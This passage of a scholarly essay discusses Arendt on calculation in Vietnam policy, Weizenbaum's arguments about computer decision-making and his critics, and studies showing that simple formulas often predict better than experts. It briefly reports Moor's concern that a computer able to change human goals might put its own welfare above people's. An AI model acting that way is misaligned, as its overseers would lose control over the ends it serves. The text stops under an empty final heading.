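Officials did not always forget the stakes, either. In a 1967 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the writer put the chances at "75–25" that a ground attack on North Vietnam would bring China into the war, and totally opposed the attack for that reason. This only partly tests Arendt's claim, because her example concerns an unlikely disaster and the writer thought war with China likely. William Bundy's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State*, also from 1967, listed the danger of drawing in China or the Soviet Union among nine factors affecting the choice of strategy.

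### Whether a general war can have a number

Arendt's word "incalculable" also implies that no number could represent such a loss. She didn't defend this claim in *Lying in Politics*, but one can build a defence from her argument two years earlier, in *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), that no political goal could match the destructive power of modern weapons or justify their use. To say that a war is 1,000 units bad, one must be able to say what would be worth 1,000 units, and in her view no political goal would be. A nuclear war might also destroy the people and institutions that the 10-unit gain was meant to benefit.

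Arendt also doubted the officials' probability estimates. She wrote that nobody can reliably predict where human action will end, and that chance matters more on the battlefield than anywhere else. An official who wrote "20%" could not have calculated the figure from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because no one had observed a hundred American escalations and counted how many led to a general war.

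A decision theorist can reply that the choice doesn't require an exact number for the loss. If the plan has a 0.8 probability of a gain of 10 and a 0.2 probability of a loss, its expected value is negative when the loss exceeds 40. Anyone who agrees that a general war is more than four times as bad as success is good therefore has enough information to reject the plan.

Calling the loss infinite would also make the calculation useless as a guide. Any serious policy in the 1960s carried some risk of a general war. Perhaps even withdrawal did, since it might have tempted another power to take a chance elsewhere. If the loss is infinite, every policy with that risk has an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation can't favour a policy with a 1% risk over one with a 20% risk, though Arendt would surely have preferred the first. People also accept small risks of death for modest benefits,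 as when they drive to a restaurant, so it seems even a catastrophic loss can be weighed against ordinary goods.

This reply works well against a 20% risk but less well against a very small one. Suppose the probability of war is 0.1%. If war would cost 1,000 units, the expected value is about +9 and the action looks good, but if it would cost 100,000, the expected value is about −90. The decision now depends on whether the loss is 1,000 or 100,000, and no experience of nuclear war between great powers exists to settle that. A decision theorist can report both results, but someone still has to choose between them. Whoever picks the figure has already made the most important judgement, and the multiplication that follows may make it look like a finding. Arendt was right that the odds don't settle the matter, but this supports saying openly where the number came from rather than refusing to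 use one. (Whether some values can share a scale at all is a wider question about incommensurable values.)

### Thinking from other people's standpoints

Arendt developed her theory of judgement mainly in her 1970 New York lectures on Kant's political philosophy. She died in 1975, before writing her planned book on judging, so readers have had to piece the theory together from the lectures and earlier essays.

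Arendt based her account of judgement on Kant's account of beauty. A person who calls a building beautiful has no rule that proves it, but he is claiming more than that he likes it, because he expects others to agree. He can test his verdict by asking how the building would look to someone without his tastes or his interest in it. Kant called this an enlarged way of thinking. Arendt applied it to politics, where people also have to judge particular cases without a rule, and described it as training one's imagination to "go visiting".

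In earlier lectures Arendt had used the example of a slum. A visitor who wants to judge it imagines how she herself would feel if she had to live there, rather than guessing what the residents feel. Her conclusion may differ from theirs, because years of hopelessness may have dulled their sense that anything is wrong. The more standpoints she considers in this way, the better reason she has to think that her judgement is more than a private preference.

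Game theorists also have to consider the other side. A planner who models North Vietnam asks what its leaders want and how they will respond to bombing so that he can find out which American action will work. He treats the leaders' preferences as inputs, and he can predict their reactions quite accurately without asking whether their views have merit. Arendt wanted people to let another standpoint affect their view of what they were doing. The Pentagon's memos often described the Vietnamese, the allies and the American public as "audiences" whose states of mind the government had to change.

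An official in Washington who follows Arendt's method may imagine a Vietnamese farmer's situation vividly and still get it wrong. The monthly survey of villagers could correct him when more imagination could not. Arendt insisted that judgement needs facts, so she had no reason to object to the survey. Measures can therefore improve the kind of judgement she valued.

Arendt had formed her view of what happens without judgement while attending the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she wrote that he was thoughtless, rather than stupid or a monster. She meant that he could not think from anyone else's standpoint. For example, he explained at length to the Jewish policeman interrogating him why the SS had never promoted him above lieutenant colonel, and seemed to expect sympathy.

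Bromwich, in *The Evolution of the Political Lie*, writes that Arendt saw such men as conformists and careerists who could not think to question a policy. On this view, they resembled administrators in luckier countries whose ability to judge an evil system had never been tested. Bromwich adds that they may also have been enthusiasts while things were going well, which now seems likely in Eichmann's case. The historian Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), drew on interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he spoke as a committed Nazi who was proud of his work. These interviews suggest that Arendt may have mistaken his performance as a defendant for his character.

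Even if Arendt was right about Eichmann, he is poor evidence against calculation in particular. In her portrait, he relied on stock phrases and on obedience to orders and the law. The Vietnam planners questioned received opinion and were not aiming at a comparable crime. She thought they shared with him a failure to imagine the people their actions affected, but people can fail at that without using any numbers.

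### What her own evidence shows

Arendt wrote in *Lying in Politics* that the problem-solvers' methods were not at the root of the disaster, and that the ideologists of the cold war had come before them. Men such as Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, understood events through historical parallels. They had learned from Stalin that all communists took orders from Moscow, and from Hitler that any concession was another Munich, the 1938 agreement that failed to satisfy him. After visiting Saigon as Vice-President, Johnson called South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, the "Churchill of Asia". Arendt thought that these simpler methods shielded people from reality and ruined their capacity for judgement just as effectively as the problem-solvers' methods did.

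The bombing of North Vietnam is even harder to blame on the numbers. Arendt traced one of its main justifications to Walt Rostow, an economist who advised Johnson. Bernard Fall, a well-informed critic of the war, had suggested that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, might disown the war in the South if the Americans threatened some of his new industrial plants. Rostow presented this possibility as fact, claiming that Ho had an industrial complex to protect and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. But the North had too little industry for its loss to matter much. Citing another study of the war, Arendt reported that the government had chosen to bomb against the advice of McNamara's systems analysts.

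An interview with William Bundy supports Arendt's picture of Rostow. In *William P. Bundy, Oral History Interview*, Bundy (1972) discussed a memo that Rostow wrote in 1961. The interviewer suggested that Rostow assumed in it that America had always won by facing things squarely with force, and that Vietnam resembled Korea. Bundy agreed that these ideas were "very basic to Rostow's form of analysis" and thought that many others had accepted them.

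The military leaders also relied on conviction. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that only dramatic force would put real pressure on the North, and that such force could break the enemy's will. Most civilian officials wanted gradual bombing and had much less confidence that it would work. Arendt quoted the Chiefs as doubting that the attacks would be decisive, but their doubts seem to have been about limited measures rather than about bombing as such.

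These cases show that officials could lose touch with the facts even when they weren't calculating. The systems analysts did calculate in their study of firefights, and they still kept to the facts. Many of the facts that Arendt accused the government of ignoring were numbers, including the estimate of how many Viet Cong had joined locally.

Bundy's interview suggests another reason officials may stop considering facts. In November 1961 he had written a paper warning that South Vietnam might become "a wasting asset and an eyesore" under American protection. Eleven years later he recalled that the thoughts of that week "kind of vanished" after Kennedy decided to increase American help, because officials then had to carry out the decision and make the best case for it. His doubts vanished because they were no use to him in that job, not because a calculation had displaced them.

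The government also had people who judged well, but a government can ignore good judgement just as it can ignore good analysis. Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online* reproduces an account of the mid-1965 debate, in which Under Secretary of State George Ball urged Johnson to withdraw or to defend a smaller area. Ball warned that American troops would take heavy casualties in a war they were ill-equipped to fight, and called this the "last clear chance" to decide. Johnson heard the argument and sent the troops.

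Commentators have mostly treated the essay as a warning about clever people who deceive themselves. *Lying and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2011) concludes that when the facts contradicted the problem-solvers' theories and calculations, they decided that the facts must be wrong. This summary captures Arendt's complaint about their confidence, but it leaves out the ideologists and makes the problem-solvers more deliberate than she did. She thought self-deception could not fully explain the problem-solvers, because people who deceive themselves still distinguish truth from falsehood, and a fully defactualised mind does not. *The Danger of Intellectuals* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) discusses a related passage from her book *On Violence* (Arendt, 1969) and counts her warning about educated elites in government among her most counter-intuitive claims. In that passage, Arendt complained that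 the government's scientifically minded advisers "do not think". She called thinking an "uncomputerizable activity" and contrasted it with working out the consequences of hypotheses.

Arendt explained the disaster by the officials' aims. She doubted that the evils of bureaucracy, which she elsewhere called rule by nobody, were enough to account for it. Officials had welcomed both the ideologists' parallels and the problem-solvers' percentages, she argued, because their policy never depended on what Vietnam was like. They regarded the country as a domino or a test case, and above all they wanted the United States to look like the greatest power in the world. Even an accurate report that they were losing the villages would not have addressed that main concern.

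## Weizenbaum on decisions computers ought not to make

Arendt's officials did most of their calculating in memos, which other people could at least read and dispute. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worried about what would happen when officials left the calculating to machines. He too had fled Nazi Germany, at 13, and the memory affected how he saw his profession. In *Judging Computation*, Berry (2024) quotes him as saying that the behaviour of German academics under Hitler "weighed on me very heavily", and that he could not sit by while MIT behaved the same way.

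### From ELIZA to a book

Weizenbaum was already well known for ELIZA, a program for typed conversation that he described in a 1966 paper. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who followed Carl Rogers's methods and encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because the therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world, which suited a program with almost no such knowledge.

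Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, explains that ELIZA scanned a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword had a rank and rules for taking the sentence apart and turning it into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. A user who typed "I think everybody laughs at me" might therefore get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

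Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and addressed it in intimate terms. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) reports that these reactions moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

ELIZA showed that people will credit a machine with understanding on very little evidence, though it made no important decisions and so could not show that computers would make them badly. Weizenbaum (1972) had already argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article in *Science*, that most of the harm computers could do depended on the properties people attributed to them, rather than on what the machines could do.

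### Instrumental reason and the electronic barrier

Near the start of the book, Weizenbaum quoted Arendt's charge that the makers of Vietnam policy calculated instead of judging, and that they had an "utterly irrational confidence in the calculability of reality". He used the quotation to support his historical claim that computers had only strengthened older pressures on people to see themselves and their society as mechanisms. Arendt's officials support this claim because they needed no computer to think as they did. Her essay also describes ideologists who lost touch with the facts without calculating anything. They fit his claim less well, and the passage he quoted does not mention them.

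Weizenbaum used the term *instrumental reason*, associated with the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, for the habit of taking a goal as given and looking for the most effective way to reach it. Everyone has to reason this way sometimes, as a doctor does when choosing an antibiotic. Weizenbaum objected when it crowded out questions about the goal. In a 1972 article, he complained that people who might once have asked whether a thing was good now asked whether it would work, and that they asked what electronics would make huge data banks safe when they might have asked whether they needed them.

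Weizenbaum's most striking example came from the Vietnam War. According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a group of scientists wanted to stop the bombing but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed using landmines on a large scale instead. The proposal came from Jason, a group of some forty academics who advised the Pentagon, including several of the best-known physicists in America. Science for the People, an organisation of activist scientists, describes the group's 1966 plan as a system of sensors, communications links, aircraft, mines and bombs meant to stop soldiers and supplies from reaching South Vietnam.

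The Pentagon adapted and expanded the plan. By 1968 the Air Force was running Operation Igloo White from a surveillance centre in Thailand. The centre was the largest building in Southeast Asia, according to *The Closed World*, a history of computing in the cold war. Technicians there watched displays controlled by IBM computers, which received signals from thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. The Air Force had disguised the sensors as twigs, jungle plants and animal droppings.

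The scientists had argued that the bombing was ineffective and that something else would work better. They accepted the goal of stopping the traffic and questioned only the method. If the bombing had worked, their argument would have supported it. Someone who says that it is wrong to bomb villages doesn't have to suggest a better way to stop trucks.

In the scientists' defence, they may have expected the Pentagon to ignore a moral objection and hoped that a barrier would kill fewer people. Effectiveness also matters morally, since bombing that kills villagers and achieves nothing is worse than bombing that at least shortens a war. McNamara's systems analysts had advised against bombing the North, so instrumental reason did not always lead people to favour more violence. The example shows that an argument about means can't rule out a bad end, but not that such arguments lead people to bad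 ends.

John McCarthy, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, reviewed the book harshly, and the two men exchanged replies. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that when the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a computer and got wrong answers, he would criticise the assumptions and not rationality itself. This is a good answer when officials have made a mistake, but it is less useful in the case of the barrier, because accurate assumptions about how many trucks the sensors would detect could not settle whether to mine the trail.

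Weizenbaum also feared that people who thought of human beings as machines would treat them as machines. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) disputed this on historical grounds in *Weizenbaum book*, a review he sent to *The New York Times*. He observed that the most savage tyrannies, including Nazism, had never doubted that human life contained some unique vital force, but believed that their own people had more than an equal share of it. Lederberg's point makes it hard to treat mechanistic thinking as the main danger, though Weizenbaum could still say that it is one of several.

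### Deciding and choosing

The book's best-known argument separates *deciding* from *choosing*. The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short online account of the book, explains that deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, whereas choosing is a product of judgement and part of what makes us human.

Weizenbaum gave two reasons why computers ought not to make certain decisions. The first is that a computer only applies logic, so it follows, in a phrase Berry quotes, "a logical process which could have only one outcome". The second is that a person can weigh things that share no common unit, such as a prisoner's remorse and his victim's fear, while a computer has to turn them into numbers before it can compare them. If important decisions require this kind of weighing, a computer can calculate a decision but cannot choose as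 a person does.

Weizenbaum wrote in his book that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer might attain. He pointed to the page in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) because McCarthy had read him as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people.

The premise that a computer can reach only one result does little to support the argument. If a judge's brain obeys the laws of physics, her sentence may also have been the only one she could have reached, and we would still call it a judgement. A programmer could make a computer's results unpredictable by adding a random draw, but that would bring the computer no closer to choosing.

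The premise about comparing unlike things is more promising. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, examined Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts). Samuel estimated that calculating every possible game would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored each resulting position by multiplying features of the board by weights and adding the results. It adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself, and eventually beat a champion.

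Suppose that a simpler version considers only two features:

score = (3 × lead in pieces) + (1 × central squares held).

A position with a lead of two pieces and one central square scores 7, while a position with a lead of one piece and five central squares scores 8, so the program chooses the second. If it keeps losing such games, it may raise the weight on pieces from 3 to 5. The scores are then 11 and 10, and it chooses the first.

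Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought the checkers program clearly investigates options, evaluates them and selects one. He added that people often do this unconsciously, as when they drive through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. So neither conscious thought nor some mysterious power of comparison separates human decisions from computed ones.

However, the program can learn how many central squares a piece is worth only because both contribute to winning and it can check who won. A judge who weighs remorse against deterrence has no final score from which to learn that she gave remorse too much weight. She might learn whether the prisoner offended again, but she couldn't infer from this how much mercy he had deserved. Computers can therefore weigh unlike things, contrary to the argument about choosing, but the argument still holds where there is no agreed further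 goal to determine the weights.

### A correct verdict on the wrong basis

Weizenbaum had a separate argument that did not depend on what computers can do. He allowed that they might sometimes reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. To understand certain human affairs, one has to have lived a human life.
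2. A computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a person who grows up among other people, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in these affairs.
3. A judge or psychiatrist should decide on the basis of such an understanding, and a correct result does not make up for the lack of it.
4. People therefore ought not to give these tasks to computers, even if the computers get them right.

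McCarthy disputed the idea that understanding depends on experience, pointing out that people who can neither see nor hear can develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This shows that understanding does not require any particular sense. But a child who is deaf and blind still has a body that gets hungry and hurt, and usually has parents who hold her, so she has shared much more of human life than a computer.

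Lederberg disliked most of the book but found this part persuasive. He agreed that compassion and judgement rest on a lifetime's experience of being human, or, as he put it, of having shared love. He added that we should hold the people we trust for moral leadership to the same standard, which not all of them would meet.

Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know little about a community's customs and still treat its sick better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at diagnosing one. But these examples are medical, and Weizenbaum might reply that bacteria behave much the same way whatever the patient's life has been like. It's less clear that an outsider can tell whether a defendant's apology is sincere.

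Benjamin Kuipers, a researcher at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, accepted that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) concluded that a computer would make an unsuitable judge or psychiatrist, but he called this a technical judgement and not a moral one. If the objection to a computer judge is that it would misunderstand people and therefore decide badly, the objection no longer applies once the computer decides well, so Weizenbaum needed a reason that would apply even then.

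#### What counts as a basis

Moor noticed that Weizenbaum's word "basis" could refer either to a computer's internal workings or to the reasons it gives. Comparing internal workings settles little. Samuel's program looked ahead as a human player does but scored positions differently, so whether it played on a human basis depends on which feature one describes.

Reasons matter more, and Moor explained when. Some decisions have what he called clear standards. A bettor either picks the winning horse or doesn't, and if he wins consistently, nobody minds that he cannot explain how. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas mostly on questions of this kind. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so anyone who doubts her competence has to look at her reasons for particular grades. Sentencing and psychiatric judgement also have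 fuzzy standards.

Moor's example of a computer that gave reasons was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients. It used more than 200 rules, each stating what to conclude or do under certain conditions. When a doctor asked, it could show why it needed a piece of information or which rules had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor thought it at least conceivable that a computer might one day justify a verdict with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and he saw no reason why people would have to reject that justification.

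This refutes the words "always and necessarily" in Weizenbaum's claim about bases. In the same discussion, he wrote more cautiously that since people did not now have any way of making computers wise, they ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom. Moor could accept this version because it allows that someone may later find a way.

#### Harm that a correct result would not show

Weizenbaum explained his objection most fully in his reply to McCarthy about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" some disorders but terribly harms the patient. He feared that treatment by computer would encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would eventually spread through the culture.

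McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He was willing to test any computer therapist for side effects, as doctors test other treatments, though he thought it premature to build one. This partly answers the objection, since a trial could show whether patients came to think less of themselves. But a trial would not detect a change in how everyone else thinks about people, because patients who received other treatment would live in the same culture. Weizenbaum had little evidence for the harm he predicted, but a successful trial would not rule it out.

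Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought the whole book rested on the moral principle that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. He found the principle hard to apply. We want election officials to treat voters as anonymous, and examiners to grade students without knowing their names. Weizenbaum had already allowed for something like this in his response to McCarthy, where he wrote that a surgeon has to distance himself from a patient while he cuts, but should still see a whole person somewhere in his mind. The principle doesn't settle whether a judge needs to keep more of that awareness than an examiner does.

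One reason applies particularly to courts and concerns what people owe to one another. University of Oxford's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that computers' decisions need not be morally worse than ours but are different in kind, because a computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of a moral reason. Suppose a human judge and a computer each impose a five-year sentence and write identical opinions. Their reasons are equally good by Moor's test. The prisoner might still feel that the human judge knew what losing five years would mean, and that he could hold her responsible if she had wronged him.

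Other prisoners might prefer whichever judge made fewer mistakes, and they wouldn't obviously be confused. After Moor's and McCarthy's replies, the argument about bases holds up only as the narrower claim that people facing certain decisions are entitled to a human being who understands what is at stake for them. That claim has to be argued separately for each kind of decision, and a large enough difference in accuracy might outweigh the entitlement.

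### Programs without authors

Weizenbaum's third argument is about programs that nobody understands, and he set it out most clearly in the *Science* article. He began with two programs he admired, Dendral, which identified the structure of molecules, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Both drew on theories that people had written down. Unless the program had an error, anyone who rejected a Mathlab result was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory and could argue about it.

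Weizenbaum wrote that governments and armies relied on programs such as the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers had spent years on them, adding one technique to another until the result seemed to work. By the time a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no single person or small group could understand it. People then made decisions according to rules that nobody knew explicitly. They could not safely change those rules, because a substantial change to a program that nobody understands is likely to break it.

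To answer for a decision, someone has to be able to say how it was reached and whether that was right. With the Pentagon's systems nobody could, so Weizenbaum concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". These systems, he wrote, had in a very real sense no authors. By contrast, when his father settled arguments by telling him that "it is written", Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine the human author, work out their values, and agree or disagree.

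In the book, Weizenbaum says that even huge systems can be understood if they are models of very robust theories, so size alone does not make a program incomprehensible. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* makes this harder to accept with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. A person who wants to contest a decision usually needs to know the reason for it, which a general account of the program may not supply.

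#### Understanding, testing and overriding

McCarthy's advice to blame the assumptions doesn't help when nobody understands the program well enough to find them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Weizenbaum quoted, had warned in 1960 that people might not understand how a machine worked until it had finished its task, when their criticism would be too late. Something similar happened with the Hamlet Evaluation System, though more because of secrecy than complexity. Economists reconstructed its scores only decades after the bombing.

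Buchanan and Lederberg had both worked on Dendral, so they knew what an intelligible program required. Buchanan admitted that programs were hard to understand, which he called a great shortcoming. He thought programmers could make them easier to understand by having them display their reasoning and let users question their assumptions. He also expected a competent manager to understand the basis of a program's decisions and to remain able and willing to override them. His response is more a list of conditions than a rebuttal, and the systems Weizenbaum described did not meet those conditions.

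Lederberg disagreed more deeply. He doubted that programs written out in detail could solve some of the hardest problems, and he favoured letting programs grow more complex from a starting design. (Language models fit this description, since developers train them on text instead of writing their rules by hand.) We might then solve problems without understanding how. He regarded each such program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", and did not want anyone to trust it merely because its designers were intelligent.

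Doctors already rely on results without understanding when they prescribe a drug that has passed its trials before anyone knows how it works. Experience can validate a program in a similar way, but only where people can recognise success and survive failure. Weizenbaum reported that in September 1971 a programming error had destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, and noted that a similar error in a military command system could launch nuclear missiles. Nobody can learn from a series of such launches. Where standards are unclear, as in criminal sentencing, even a long record of decisions may not show how many were right.

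#### Who answers for the result

Somebody is still responsible for what an incomprehensible program does, because somebody bought it and somebody told officials to rely on it. Later in the same article, Weizenbaum himself insisted that computer scientists are responsible for their actions and the consequences, and he rejected the excuse that someone else would build the system if they did not. Kuipers thought that, until people knew what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, they must make it "emphatically clear" that a human is responsible for any act of a machine.

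Kuipers's rule ensures that somebody can be blamed for a decision, but not that this person can explain it. Suppose a parole board relies on a program that has performed well in trials but that nobody understands, and a prisoner asks why he has to stay in prison. The chairman can explain why the board uses the program, but he can't say what about this prisoner led to the refusal, or whether it was fair to count it against him. To defend the refusal itself, he would have to find reasons of his own.

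Officials can also avoid responsibility when a program is easy to understand. Moor imagined a company whose spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the fifth of the employees with the least seniority. Managers chose to dismiss people and chose seniority as the test, and a clerk could have produced the list by hand. An intelligible program does not prevent this evasion, but it lets employees expose it if they can see the program.

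The replies therefore weaken Weizenbaum's argument about incomprehensible programs the least. Buchanan's conditions accept its main premise, and Lederberg's alternative works only where results are clear and mistakes are tolerable. The argument is also Weizenbaum's most limited, because it would give no grounds for keeping computers out of court if someone built one whose reasons people could follow.

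### Who draws the line

Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refuse some projects altogether. Buchanan summarises the book's criteria as ruling out tools that represent an attack on life itself, machines that take the place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Weizenbaum offered these criteria as his own and urged others to find the courage to say no when their inner voice told them something was wrong.

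Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to be useful in the next century would have unforeseeable effects. He also wrote that knowing someone has consulted his conscience doesn't necessarily make us feel safer, since we don't know what it tells him. In a passage on recombinant DNA research, Weizenbaum had asked why a scientist should have to explain a refusal to treat life as an object. Buchanan answered that without such explanations the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions. This is a serious problem for Weizenbaum. He had complained that the Pentagon's systems gave people no basis for challenging the computer's output, and a decision based on conscience is just as hard to challenge if the person gives no reasons for it.

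Moor tried to draw the line with reasons that anyone could examine. He considered three rules and gave a counterexample to each:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than doctors and save many lives, the doctors' wish to decide would not be a good enough reason to let patients die.
- Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. But some factory work and long space flights may be so tedious or dangerous that it would be better to accept a somewhat less competent machine.
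- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But suppose that computers drove cars much more safely than people did, and that accidents soared whenever passengers took over. It might then be better to prevent them from taking over.

Moor concluded that people should judge each use of a computer by its consequences. They should ask what the computer is competent to do, how this has been demonstrated, and why using it serves their goals better than using a person. He warned that economic pressure could lead them to stop asking. The only decisions he reserved entirely for people were those about basic goals and values and the priorities among them, such as promoting human life and happiness or reducing suffering. His reason was that we want computers to work for our ends, and a computer that could change those ends might come to put its own welfare above ours. He didn't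 argue that computers would be bad at these decisions.

Moor thought this ruled out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that Moor's distinction fails because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Moor's example of the driverless car shows what this could mean. Suppose its designers want it to protect life and to get passengers to work on time. Whenever the car sets its speed on a street where children are playing, it applies a priority among these goals, namely how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

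Moor could reply that the designers set this priority and the car merely applies it. That is plausible if the designers thought about children in the street beforehand. But a judge faces conflicts between mercy, deterrence and fairness that no legislature has ranked in advance. If she has to rank them herself to pass sentence, then by Moor's own rule computers should never decide sentences.

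## When statistical rules predict better than experts

Arendt and Weizenbaum feared that calculation would displace good judgement, but neither tested how well experts usually judge. Psychologists had already begun to test this. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared forecasts made by trained people with forecasts made by formulas. The formulas were generally at least as accurate.

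In a typical comparison, an expert and a formula receive the same information about a group of people, such as their test scores and life histories. The expert uses her judgement to weigh each case, while the formula combines the facts in a fixed way. Researchers then check both sets of forecasts against what happened, such as which patients were later diagnosed with psychosis. Forecasting questions like these have what Moor called clear standards, because the outcome shows which forecasts were right.

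Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, examined 136 studies comparing formulas with experts and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. In a 2000 meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and four colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties.

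Experts often predict only as well as a formula does. Because a formula costs almost nothing to run, an institution that cares only about accuracy has little reason to pay an expert in those cases. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, arguing that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to ignore most of the evidence and obey "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

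### Why crude formulas work

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that even badly made formulas could beat experts. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how the University of Oregon chose graduate students in psychology. An admissions committee rated the applicants, and the faculty later rated the students it had admitted. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only .19, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 when Dawes fitted its weights to some students and tested it on others. When he gave the three measures equal weight, the correlation rose to .48. (The committee's figure is shaky because he could calculate it for only 23 of the 111 students.)

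Measures must be on the same scale before they can be weighted equally. Dawes imagined one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.8 below in grades, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.4 above on the test and 0.8 above in grades, for a total of 1.2, and so ranks higher, a comparison few professors could make reliably by eye.

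Dawes compared several methods on the same predictions. The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome, averaged when a method involved many judges or formulas.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
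| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Even formulas with random weights predicted better, on average, than the judges. Dawes and a colleague had a computer draw 10,000 sets of weights for each problem, fixing only the direction of each variable, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour.

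They could do so partly because the exact weights matter less than people expect. If two measures are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first twice and one that counts the second twice still have a correlation of .80 with each other, so they rank people in much the same order. Adding several weak measures also cancels some of the error in each. If a formula adds M standardised measures that each have a correlation of r with the outcome, and of c with one another, then

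correlation of the sum with the outcome = M × r ÷ √(M + M(M − 1) × c).

If three measures each correlate .3 with the outcome (r) and .2 with one another (c), their equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.9 ÷ √4.2, or about .44, with the outcome, which is much higher than .3. Fitted weights can beat equal ones, but only with enough data. With few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes reports that it may take 15 or 20 cases per variable before they predict better for new people. *Psychological AI* describes a recent method that applies the same idea to predicting whether defendants will appear in court. The method selects a few variables, fits their weights, and then rounds the weights, giving up precision to improve the forecast.

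Dawes's crudest formula predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns that researchers should ask about happiness before the counting starts; one woman decided to file for divorce after adding up her totals.

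Experts are still necessary, as Dawes recognised. He described a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, coded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. Coding those features still required someone who knew what to look for under the microscope. The formula replaced only the last step, combining the features into one number.

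### What inconsistency costs

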